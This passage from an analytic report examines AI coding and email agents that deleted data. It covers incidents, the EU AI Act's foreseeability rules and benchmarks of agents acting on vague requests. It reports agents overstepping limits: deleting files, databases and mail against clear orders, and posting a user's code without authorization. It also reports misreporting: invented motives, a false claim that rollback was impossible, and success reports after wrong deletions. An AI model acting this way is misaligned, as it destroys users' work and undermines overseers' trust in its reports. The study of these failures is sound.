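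| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Change only the copy | Deleted the original through links | Misleading surroundings | Whether the single account is accurate |
| Baude, November 2026 | Update page numbers | Deleted a syllabus and notes | Broken instruction, provisionally | Which model and tools were involved |

Reddit readers in September, Yue herself in February, and Ji and colleagues in the PocketOS case each attributed the problem to the user or the wording. But according to the available accounts, the users in these three cases had given clear orders, and none of the five cases was caused by an ambiguous sentence.

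News reports are a poor guide to how often ambiguous instructions cause harm, and controlled tests are a better one. An agent that defies a plain order is more newsworthy than one that picks the wrong one of two branches, and users who see that their own words allowed the result may not want to post about it.

### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence of cause

All five agents produced messages that read like confessions, and much of the coverage relies on them. The PocketOS agent's message to Crane included the sentence "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". This is easy to mistake for a witness statement.

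A language model writes such a message as it writes any other text, by continuing from what is in its context window. It has no separate record of the process that led to its earlier actions. If the list of commands is still in the window, the message may summarize them correctly. But the list doesn't contain a motive, so the model fills in the sort of thing people say after an accident. Baude's agent blamed "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Lemkin's claimed to have "panicked", which nothing in a log could confirm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and then answered "Sorry, typo", which a log could confirm.

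The user's question also shapes the answer. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. Baude's agent told him "You're right to be angry", and Yue's told her "you're right to be upset". When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her go-ahead, it answered that it did and that it had broken the rule. Her question had just put the rule back into the context window, so the agent could truthfully say it remembered the rule even if compression had removed it before the agent deleted her mail. An investigator therefore can't tell from the reply whether the agent ignored the rule or no longer had it.

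A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible but false, even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model approximated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This was a small model and an easy sum, and newer models may describe themselves better.

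Factual claims in these messages need checking as well. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked.

The messages still have some use as leads. The agent in the September case told its user, in effect, to stop and read because it had broken something, and it helps to learn that early. The PocketOS agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything is easy to check against the conversation. Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted deserves more weight than an account it gives later, because the earlier text was part of the input to the next step. However, that reasoning can still leave out whatever mattered most.

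### Whether an ambiguous sentence is a use error

IEC defines use error as a user's act or omission that leads to a result different from what the maker intended or the user expected. An investigator can check each part of this definition separately, and the instruction "Delete the old branch" meets all of them.

Baude's request also meets every part, because he typed something that led to a result he did not expect. This is odd, since there was nothing wrong with the request. Only the exclusion for malfunctions keeps his case out, so for AI agents, distinguishing operator error from other failures depends mostly on that exclusion.

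An engineer can determine whether an infusion pump malfunctioned by comparing its behavior with its specification, but no specification lists the right response to every English sentence. An investigator can instead ask whether the AI's action fits any reasonable reading of the instruction, given everything the user and the deployer had told the system. Deleting a syllabus fits no reading of a request to update page numbers, and no reading of Yue's message allowed her agent to delete mail unprompted, but deleting the colleague's branch does fit a reading of the programmer's request.

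The test has to use what people told the *system*, not only what was still in the model's context window. Otherwise, if a harness lost a user's rule, the test could count the harness's failure as a use error.

The other kinds are easier to classify. A programmer who pastes the wrong branch name has made a use error, since the agent followed the instruction as written. A programmer who knowingly switches off a safeguard may have committed abnormal use instead, if no reasonable control remained.

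A stronger objection to calling the programmer's ambiguous request an error is that the product invites people to type as they talk, and people leave things out when they talk. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter in a design guide from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, supports this view by treating loose input as something to plan for. It says that designers of conventional software typically define "user errors" from their own point of view and blame the user for misuse. For AI products, it adds *context errors*, in which the system makes a wrong assumption about what the user wants. It also describes *input errors*, which come from users expecting the system to understand what they really mean, and recommends that the product respond to a typing error by asking "Did you mean...?"

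The programmer's request about "the old branch" was normal use. The usual objection is that a human colleague could also have misunderstood the phrase, and that a tool cannot supply a fact nobody gave it. Both points are true, but they concern whether the agent could have picked the right branch, not the programmer's conduct.

Normal use includes use errors, so the investigator can record the branch case as both normal use and a use error. Here "use error" means only that the wording contributed to a result the programmer did not expect. The entry would differ if the tool had a separate field for the branch's exact name and the programmer had typed "the old one" into it. Even then, the investigator would have to ask why the tool accepted it.

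### Hindsight and the nearest human

Anyone who reads an incident record already knows how it ends, and this makes the ending look more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those people judged that outcome more likely than people who had not been told did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

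The size of the loss distorts judgment too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to review cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. By the same logic, the fact that Dropbox worked should not change how we judge Baude's request or Claude's deletion.

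In the September case, the developer trusted the agent after ten jobs in a row had gone well, though hindsight makes that trust look foolish. Yue also had weeks of good results behind her. Both records were real evidence, even though neither included the condition that caused the trouble. Hindsight also distorts how people judge designers, because a missing confirmation step looks like an obvious flaw once someone has lost a database. A simple precaution is to find someone who does not know the outcome and show them the instruction and what the user could see at the time. That person can write down what the words might mean and what they would expect the agent to do.

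Blame also tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone* in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators who had relied on the light.

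Elish's idea of the crumple zone partly fits the Reddit thread about the 48,000 files. The developer had given a clear order and could not see that a script was about to follow 614 links out of the copy, but did control the backups. The commenters were right that a remote copy would have saved the files, but wrong to treat the lack of one as the reason the files disappeared. People can also put themselves in the crumple zone, as Yue did when she took the blame for an agent that had ignored both her rule and her order to stop.

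An agent's apology can also shift blame away from people. Headlines about a "rogue" or "humbled" AI present the software as the culprit, although people chose its permissions and decided when the harness would ask before acting. Crane objected to this in his own case, writing, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API." He blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protections for them. Crane also has an interest in where the blame falls, since an investigator would also ask PocketOS how its agent got access to a working token.

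## Judging whether the misinstruction was reasonably foreseeable

Once an investigator knows that the user's words allowed the harmful action, they next ask whether the maker should have expected words like those. For a medical device, they start from its stated purpose. A glucose meter measures the glucose in a drop of blood, so its maker can go through each task involved and ask how people will get it wrong. Someone who tries the meter on a drop of soup is clearly misusing it.

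A general-purpose AI agent may draft letters, sort email, edit code and book flights, and its maker may advertise it for almost anything a person can type. This makes it hard to say what counts as misuse, or to list the agent's tasks, which is where a device maker would begin.

### Two definitions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act faces this problem because it took its concepts from product-safety law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, a law firm's copy of the Act's glossary, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation determine what that use is. The glossary defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour"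 or from interaction with other systems.

The part about human behaviour is close to ISO 14971's definition. The part about other systems has no counterpart in that definition. It suits agents well because they often go wrong when they interact with other programs, as happened with the 614 Windows junctions.

A *provider*, in the Act, is whoever develops a system or has it developed, and then offers it under their own name. That covers a developer that sells its own agent, and also a company that wraps another firm's model in its own harness and brand. (The Act also calls every company in the supply chain an "operator", which has nothing to do with operator error.)

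According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), misuse is by definition use outside the intended purpose. A coding tool is meant to handle requests like "Delete the old branch", so that request is not misuse, even if the programmer worded it loosely. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must still identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, then evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. An investigator can therefore ask whether an error was foreseeable without first deciding whether it was misuse.

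### Which duties use these terms, and from when

Article 9 applies only to *high-risk* systems, meaning those for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both definitions but postponed the high-risk duties by more than a year for the listed uses and by a year for products.

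| Duty that refers to foreseeable misuse | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and manage risks (Article 9) | High-risk | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Warn of risky circumstances in the instructions (Article 13) | High-risk | Same dates |
| Enable human oversight that limits the risks (Article 14) | High-risk | Same dates |
| Guard against certain sexual images (Article 5) | Any | 2 December 2026 |

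A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For an agent whose maker replaces the model several times a year, whether the duties apply will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

The new ban in Article 5 covers intimate images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. It applies even to systems that their providers never meant to produce such images. A provider may not offer a system if its design makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban on *using* a system is narrower and applies only to a deployer who sets out to make such material. The European Union explains in a recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, that the ban on use does not cover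 accidental generation. If an employee's clumsy request accidentally produced such an image, the employer would not have broken the ban on use, but the company that offered the system might have broken the ban on offering it.

None of this gives the programmer a claim for the lost branch, because editing code is not one of the listed high-risk uses and Article 9 deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a deleted file rarely affects. In cases like this, the Act is useful as a detailed framework for asking whether the misinstruction was reasonably foreseeable.

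### Whether a product for everything can carry such duties

In September 2022, while the EU's institutions were negotiating the Act, ten trade associations urged them to leave general-purpose AI out of it. BSA (2022), the software industry group that led the effort, said including it would place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, and called for a balanced allocation of responsibilities along the supply chain. The argument for this position is that a maker identifies misuse by comparing what people do with what the product is for, and it cannot do this for a tool without a set purpose. On this view, the company that uses the tool for a particular job should look for misuse, because it does have a purpose in mind.

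The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the current Act in a similar way. It argues that because organizations decide what to do with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, they define the intended purpose, not the AI company, and may take on a provider's duties if they choose a high-risk use. But the Act's definition refers to the use "intended by the provider". Under Article 25, someone else who changes that purpose becomes a provider if the change makes the system high-risk. An organization can hardly change the purpose, though, if the provider has already offered the system for every use.

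Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as DLA Piper notes, high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's terms, advertising and documentation present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the rest of the marketing invited them. This reading counters the industry's argument, because a product sold for everything would have a very wide purpose rather than none. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

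Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, accept that some systems have no intended purpose but see this as a problem with the Act. They note that GPT-3, one such system, came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. Lawmakers still built the law around end uses because they pictured AI as statistical software applied to one decision at a time. Adding general-purpose systems later was, in their phrase, like fitting a square peg into a round hole. If they are right, the missing purpose is a flaw in the law's concepts and does not excuse the makers. They wrote before the Act's text was final, so their criticism is stronger against its basic structure than against any particular article now in force.

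Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that each company should assess the risks visible from its own position, so that none can escape responsibility by saying the harm was somebody else's concern. The company that trains a model can foresee generic risks, such as the model's tendency to produce disinformation. The company that deploys it knows the setting and the people. A hospital, for example, can foresee that its doctors may rely too much on a diagnostic tool. BSA took a similar position in July 2026, when it told a US Senate committee that responsibilities should fit a company's role so that the company can fulfill them.

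For agents, this division works only if the companies share what they know. A developer may know that its model tends to pick the most recent file when a request fits several, while the deployer knows that its staff keep drafts and signed contracts in one folder, and neither fact is alarming alone. The 2026 amendments help a little. When another company takes over as provider of a system that has become high-risk, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

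*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* relies less on purpose than on the word "reasonably". It treats foreseeability as what a reasonable provider, with current knowledge of human behavior and the setting, ought to predict. The effort a provider owes rises with the severity and uncertainty of the risk. This resembles the test for negligence, except that the provider must apply it before anyone is harmed.

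The dispute over purpose matters less for misinstructions than both sides suggest. The maker of a general-purpose agent may not know whether a given customer will use it for code or for travel, but the maker does know that customers will give the agent orders in everyday language and that the agent will act on them. Whatever the customer's line of work, the maker can foresee that somebody will ask the agent to delete, send or buy something and be vague about which item they mean.

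### Four criteria

The Act does not explain how to decide whether behavior is reasonably foreseeable. Device practice and the wording of the Act suggest four criteria:

- **Prior occurrence:** the same error, or one much like it, has happened before.
- **Predictable behavior:** the error follows from how people ordinarily speak and work.
- **Testing:** a trial with ordinary users would have shown it.
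- **Severity:** the possible harm was serious enough that the maker had to look for ways it could come about.

Several of these also appear in the new Article 5. One criterion is whether the outcome is "reproducible", which a test can show. The article also requires safeguards that correct "observed or reported misuse", which corresponds to prior occurrence.

### Prior occurrence and the arithmetic of scale

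A past incident is the easiest evidence to use because it has a date. PocketOS lost its data in April 2026, after the Replit deletion of July 2025. By then, no maker of coding agents could say that confusion between test and live databases was unheard of.

Judging foreseeability by past incidents makes the answer depend mostly on how many people use the product. An error that users make once in ten million instructions is more likely to have already occurred in a widely used product than in one with few users.

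| Who is counting | Instructions a day | How often the error occurs |
|---|---|---|
| One busy user | 20 | Once in about 1,370 years |
| A company with 500 such users | 10,000 | Once in about 2.7 years |
| A small product | 1 million | Once in 10 days |
| A very large product | 1 billion | 100 times a day |

At a billion instructions a day, this error occurs 36,500 times a year on the maker's product. Almost anything a person could plausibly type has "happened before" on such a product, including things no sensible designer would plan for, so the criterion hardly excludes anything. When a new product goes on sale, nothing has happened yet, so the same criterion would excuse the maker from foreseeing even the most obvious errors.

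The maker may also not learn of an error. If one in a thousand of those hundred daily errors leads to a reported loss, the maker hears of one case every ten days, mixed in with unrelated complaints. A fairer test is whether the maker had a report of the error, or would have found one by searching its complaints, its logs and the public record with reasonable care.

The table also shows why both sides of a dispute can be sincere. Each user makes this mistake only once, so it seems to them like a freak event. Only the maker can see that it happens regularly across all users.

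### Predictable behavior

This criterion can be applied before any incident occurs. Under Recital 65 of the Act, providers should cover uses that may reasonably be expected to result from "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. Much of how people give instructions is predictable in this sense. They leave out what they think the listener already knows, use vague references such as "it" and "the old one", type in a hurry, and stop checking after a run of successes.

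A maker's predictions about misinstruction have to fit the actual users. Article 9 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the presumable context of use. A maker can expect a programmer to know that branches have names, but it can't expect a law professor to know which folders an assistant can change.

The weakness of the criterion is that almost any mistake, including the programmer's phrase, seems natural in hindsight. To guard against this, the investigator can show the same list of branches to ten programmers who know nothing about the case, tell them which branch to delete, and ask them to type the request. If four of them write something that fits two branches, the error was predictable. If all ten type the full name, the maker has a much better argument that it was not.

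### What testing would have shown

The investigator has to consider what a test would have revealed, even if no test took place. The fair comparison is with the tests a careful maker runs anyway, not one designed in hindsight to catch this exact error. For a medical device, that means testing with at least 15 people from each user group, the FDA's minimum. Tests of that size are better at revealing common errors than rare ones.

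An agent's maker can run thousands of requests on disposable copies of a project, where a wrong deletion does no harm. But engineers tend to write clear test instructions because they know what the software needs, so the requests have to come from ordinary users in their own words. The files also have to be as disorderly as real ones. Summer Yue's test inbox, for instance, was far smaller than her real one.

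Large tests rarely catch a specific rare error. A trial of a million instructions has only about a 10% chance of including an error that occurs once in ten million, and a maker would need about 30 million instructions for a 95% chance. So if a good test fails to find an error, that counts in the maker's favor, but having run no test doesn't, since a maker could otherwise make every error unforeseeable by not looking. Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

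### Severity

Severity helps determine how hard the maker should have looked for possible errors, and the FDA also uses it for this purpose. It doesn't indicate how likely an error is.

An agent's maker can start with the actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting, paying, sending and publishing, and work backward from each to the requests that could trigger it by mistake. Device engineers use this method, called fault tree analysis. Its advantage is that the list of irreversible actions is short and depends on the agent's tools, which the maker or the deployer chose.

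Severity alone doesn't make a misinstruction reasonably foreseeable, because an agent with access to a bank account could in principle empty it after almost any instruction. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a provider may give less weight to a serious harm that is unlikely. Severity also varies with the setting. Deleting a folder may be trivial on a student's laptop but serious at a hospital, and the developer often can't tell which setting applies, though the deployer can.

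### Using the criteria together

The severity of the possible harm determines how thoroughly the maker should have searched for the error. Evidence about ordinary behavior and testing shows whether such a search would have found it. If the maker already had a report of the error, it did not need to search.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "make the title bigger" and it enlarges the wrong title. The error is foreseeable, because people will obviously give this instruction and any test would show that. But the user can fix the error with one click, so the maker bears very little responsibility for it.

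The branch request is also foreseeable, and more is at stake because the deletion can destroy someone else's work. People routinely refer to things by age instead of by name, and a trial in a cluttered project would probably produce such a request within a day. There is also good evidence that this kind of mistake happened before AI agents existed. Git, the program that manages branches, by default won't delete a branch whose changes nobody has merged into other work unless the user adds a special option. Its designers had evidently thought about people deleting the wrong branch.

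### Foreseeing kinds of error instead of sentences

Device makers have never had to predict a user's exact input. In the FDA's example of the patient's weight, the maker has to realize that Americans may enter pounds, but it isn't expected to guess that someone will enter 154. Similarly, an AI maker could not have foreseen the words "delete the old branch", typed in a project with those particular two branches, but that does not by itself make the misinstruction unforeseeable.

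One reason to judge foreseeability by the kind of misinstruction rather than its exact wording is that testing can easily reveal a kind of error even when each example is rare. Suppose 10,000 different sentences each occur once in ten million instructions, and all of them refer to something in a way that fits two objects. A test is very unlikely to include any particular one of these sentences. But together they make up one in a thousand instructions, so a trial of 3,000 instructions has a 95% chance of including at least one.

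Six kinds make a reasonable starting list.

| Kind | Example | Why people do it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | "Send Anna the contract", with two Annas in the address book | The speaker is thinking of only one |
| Missing limit | "Clear out my old emails", with no date or folder | The limit seems obvious |
| Wrong unit | "Order 12", when the supplier sells boxes of 12 | People count in the unit they use every day |
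| Wrong environment | "Reset the database", typed while connected to the live one | Test and live systems look alike |
| Unstated exception | "Tell all our customers about the price rise", when some have fixed-price contracts | Exceptions come to mind late |
| Outdated standing rule | A settings file still says "publish without asking", from when the site was only a draft | People forget rules they set months ago |

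Each kind of misinstruction has to be described broadly enough to cover more than one case, but specifically enough to point to a particular risk control. "The user may say something unclear" is too broad to point to a control, and "The user may call a branch old when a colleague's branch is older" covers only one case. "The request fits more than one object, and the action is hard to undo" is at a useful level because it suggests listing the objects and asking which one the user means.

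A maker may be able to foresee a kind of error even if the agent cannot detect every instance of it. An agent can count how many Annas are in the address book, and it can notice that a request would delete 40,000 emails. But it cannot tell from the request about the price rise that some customers have special contracts, and would find out only if it happened to read them. The maker can still expect unstated exceptions, but may have to handle them another way, such as by delaying mass mailings for a few minutes. How often current agents notice such problems has to be measured.

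### The precedent of medical orders

Hospitals have already faced this problem with prescriptions. A drug order is an instruction in shorthand that someone else carries out, and certain kinds of shorthand are repeatedly misread. A handwritten "U" for units can look like a zero, so a nurse may read "10U" of insulin as 100 and give ten times the dose. "QD" (once a day) resembles "QID" (four times a day). If the decimal point is faint, "1.0 mg" looks like 10 mg and ".5 mg" looks like 5 mg.

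The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, collects reports of such errors and publishes a list of error-prone abbreviations, symbols and ways of writing doses. In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, drew up a shorter "do not use" list that includes all four of these examples. The Institute's list applies to handwriting and to computer screens, including the screens of ordering systems and infusion pumps. A designer can follow it by printing "units" in full, or by building the unit into the field so that the doctor types only a number.

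The reports showed a pattern, and once that pattern was on the list, a designer who put "U" on a screen was ignoring a published hazard. Foreseeing the error did not require predicting that a particular doctor would write "10U" for a particular patient. The doctors who wrote "U" were not careless, since it was ordinary notation and they knew what they meant.

A hospital can ban a few dozen abbreviations without much loss, but an agent that refused "the old one" or "clean this up" would lose the main advantage of taking orders in plain language. A list for agents would have to describe situations, such as two matching objects, instead of forbidden words. The hospital lists also rely on people remembering to write differently, which is the weakest type of risk control, so the change to the screens is the part worth copying.

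Agent makers would also need a supply of reports, which they could get from their own logs and support requests. They could also look at cases where a user stops an agent halfway and rewrites the request, since these are the kind of close call that device makers already investigate. Press coverage won't provide these reports, because the well-known incidents mostly involve agents that broke clear instructions.

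### The objection that everything becomes foreseeable

A critic can say that if a maker has to foresee kinds of error, and a few kinds cover most mistakes, then every misinstruction is foreseeable and users no longer have to take any care.

Most ordinary misinstructions are foreseeable, just as most ways to misread a dose are. If the maker should have foreseen an error, it had to consider that error, but its design was not necessarily at fault. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information, so a maker that considered an error and had no reasonable way to reduce the risk may leave it unaddressed. Under Recital 65, dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require specific additional training of the system, though providers are encouraged to consider it. For an agent, the maker can still change the harness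 and the permissions, which provide many of the practical remedies.

An investigator should also judge foreseeability by what the maker could have known when it released the version the user was running, or when it last had a chance to change that version. Publicity in November about a new kind of accident makes later accidents of that kind foreseeable, but not one that happened in October.

The maker's duty to expect an error does not cancel the user's duty to avoid it, and both may have foreseen the same error. The programmer may know that a colleague has been working on something since spring. The agent can't know this, so it is fair to expect the programmer to mention it. A user who is shown a message that two branches match, and confirms without reading it, has missed a real chance to prevent the harm. But users can't guard against an error that each of them will make once in a thousand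 years, and even sensible advice to take more care does little to prevent it.

The worry about carelessness still has some force. Like the very reliable alarms that Strigini and Gadala describe, an agent that always asks before it deletes may make its users less watchful. They may well start typing vaguer requests, and then lose data when they give one to an agent that doesn't ask. A maker should expect this change in behavior too and test the product with users who have grown used to its checks, but the change is a poor reason to leave the checks out.

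### What would still be unforeseeable or abnormal

A few misinstructions remain that no reasonable maker would expect. Suppose two colleagues have a private joke in which "keep" means "throw away", and one of them types "keep the March files" to an agent that doesn't know the joke. "Keep" has a plain meaning here, people don't ordinarily use it to mean the opposite, and no sensible test would include this case. The maker could perhaps foresee that somebody will one day use a word in a private sense, but that description is too broad to suggest any control the maker could add.

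A misinstruction may also be unforeseeable when it arises from a new interaction with someone else's product. A cloud storage company might change its software overnight so that "archive", which used to move a file, now deletes it after a week. A user who asks an agent to archive a folder the next morning has made an ordinary request, and the agent's maker had no way to know about the change. The maker can use this excuse only briefly, because the Act's definition expressly includes interaction with other systems. The maker should therefore expect outside services to change and watch for announcements. After the first few reports, the particular change is foreseeable too.

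Abnormal use is a separate matter because it depends on what the user did deliberately and whether the maker had any reasonable way left to prevent it. Someone who words a request ambiguously on purpose, hoping the agent will delete a rival's work and take the blame, has not made an error. But if a simple confirmation naming the files and their owner would have stopped the deletion, the maker can't yet dismiss the case as abnormal use.

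The same goes for people who get around a safeguard. Under the amended Act, the European Union takes into account foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification" when weighing a provider's safeguards, though only for the banned images. By analogy, the maker of an agent should expect users to switch off prompts in the settings menu, approve a whole series of actions at once, or tell the agent to stop asking, but need not expect them to rewrite the harness to remove a lock on deletions. Doing that while knowing what the lock was for would clearly be abnormal use, provided that the lock was sound to begin with.

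## Testing whether the AI guesses or asks

A maker can foresee that users will give an agent requests that could refer to either of two objects, but only testing can show how often the agent picks one and how often it asks which one the user meant.

Researchers can keep an agent's task, files and tools the same and change only the wording of the request. If the agent deletes the right branch when the request gives its full name, but the wrong one when the request says "the old branch", the change in wording caused the different result. The researchers judge each run by comparing the system before and after it, because the agent may report a wrong deletion as a success in its closing message.

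### One task in 32 wordings

Ji and colleagues built a test of this kind, called UnderSpecBench, for the routine work of running software systems. It has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behavior of a real tool. One family is deleting stale branches, which is almost exactly the programmer's case. For each family the researchers wrote one complete instruction by hand. They then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases, which gave 2,208 prompts in all. The wording varies in three ways:

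- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to a request that leaves the agent to judge whether to act now.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique full name to phrases such as "the old one" that match several objects.
- **Stakes** have two levels. The request places the action either in a contained setting or in a shared, live one where a mistake would spread.

Each task has its own checking program, which compares the files, logs and services before and after the run. In a *safe success*, the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing more. *Wrong target* means it acted on some other object. *Overscope* means it went further than the task required, for example by using a broader command or changing something that belongs to another owner. One action, such as deleting a colleague's branch, may count as both. Either one is an *overstep*.

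If the agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a *deferral*, in which the agent only analyzed the task or described a plan. A person checked 100 of these labels, agreed with 85 and found seven cases unclear.

### What agents did when the target was vague

The results changed most with the target. These figures pool all five pairings of harness and model that the researchers tested.

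| | Uniquely named target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Safe success, when it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target, when it acted | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Overscope, when it acted | 31.4% | 87.0% |

With the vaguest wording, several objects fitted the request, but the agents went ahead in three runs out of five. According to Ji and colleagues, the logs show that the agents inferred a plausible object from the files around them and acted on it without checking.

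A vague intent reduced safe success less than a vague target did, because agents could often work out what to do if they knew which object to act on. Among runs with an action, safe success fell from 50.9% with the clearest intent to 29.4% with the vaguest. The object's exact name is therefore the most useful detail for users to add, but about a third of the actions on a uniquely named target still overstepped, mostly in scope.

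Raising the stakes barely changed how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained setting to 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. This is a weaker test than the one for targets, because only the wording of the request changed, and only between two levels. But two other studies, both described below, are consistent with this result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that agents were no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only asked for a report. Zhang, Li and colleagues found no significant overall difference between oversteps that did direct harm and those that did not. Makers therefore can't assume that an agent will slow down, as a person usually does, when told that a mistake would take down a live system.

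The type of system affected the rate of overscope more than the described stakes did. Overscope occurred in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues in a project tracker, but in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs on the two groups of tasks that change live systems, such as rerouting traffic or changing capacity. A setting that controls traffic for one service often affects others, so acting on the same vague phrase can have much wider effects in a live system.

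### How to read the headline figure

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary. This range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those that ended with a question or no action, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep, all runs | Overstep, when it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
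| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

Both versions are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run unattended needs the share of all runs. Someone investigating a deletion already knows that the agent acted, so the other column is closer to the case. (The paper also has a column for runs in which the agent did nothing. By the paper's own definitions it should bring the total with safe successes and oversteps to 100%, but the total is between 115 and 121%, so that column is best left aside.)

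Neither figure predicts how often accidents happen in practice. Only two of the 32 wordings state both the action and the target in full, and no real user types such a mix of requests. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, and the simulated systems lacked much of the context a real system has. Each task has one correct outcome, so an agent that chose a defensible alternative could count as overstepping. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, and all three models are older than the current leaders. The comparison between wordings is more reliable than the totals because these limits apply equally to clear and vague requests.

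### Missing goals and unstated rules

An instruction can also leave out what the user wants or which rules apply. *AM-Bench* covers both with 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six weaker ones in which the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the rules are ambiguous or missing. A complete request might ask for the number of lines in a file, while the ambiguous one asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary". Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

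With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of the tasks, nearly always within the rules.

| Weakness in the instruction | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
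| Missing rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked about missing goals more than twice as often as about ambiguous ones, probably because ambiguity is harder to notice than a gap. "Delete the old branch" looks complete because it has a verb and an object, and nothing in the wording signals that the agent needs to ask a question.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence against the agents, because the checking program applied rules that nobody had told them. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids opening protected profiles. The version with missing rules drops the ban and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", and the tool descriptions no longer warn that the material is private. An agent that opens that material has followed a reasonable reading of its instructions. After a similar real incident, the investigator should look first at whoever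 left out the rule and whoever wrote the tool description.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with missing rules the rate reached only 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about rules. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user's answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent did no damage before asking.

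### Exceeding the user's authority

In most of the public incidents, the instructions were clear and the agent went beyond them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds 286 tasks from 44 documented cases like these. Each task specifies the request, what counts as finishing it, and which specific actions the user has not authorized. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent read a forum. The agent posts a reply there from the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix.

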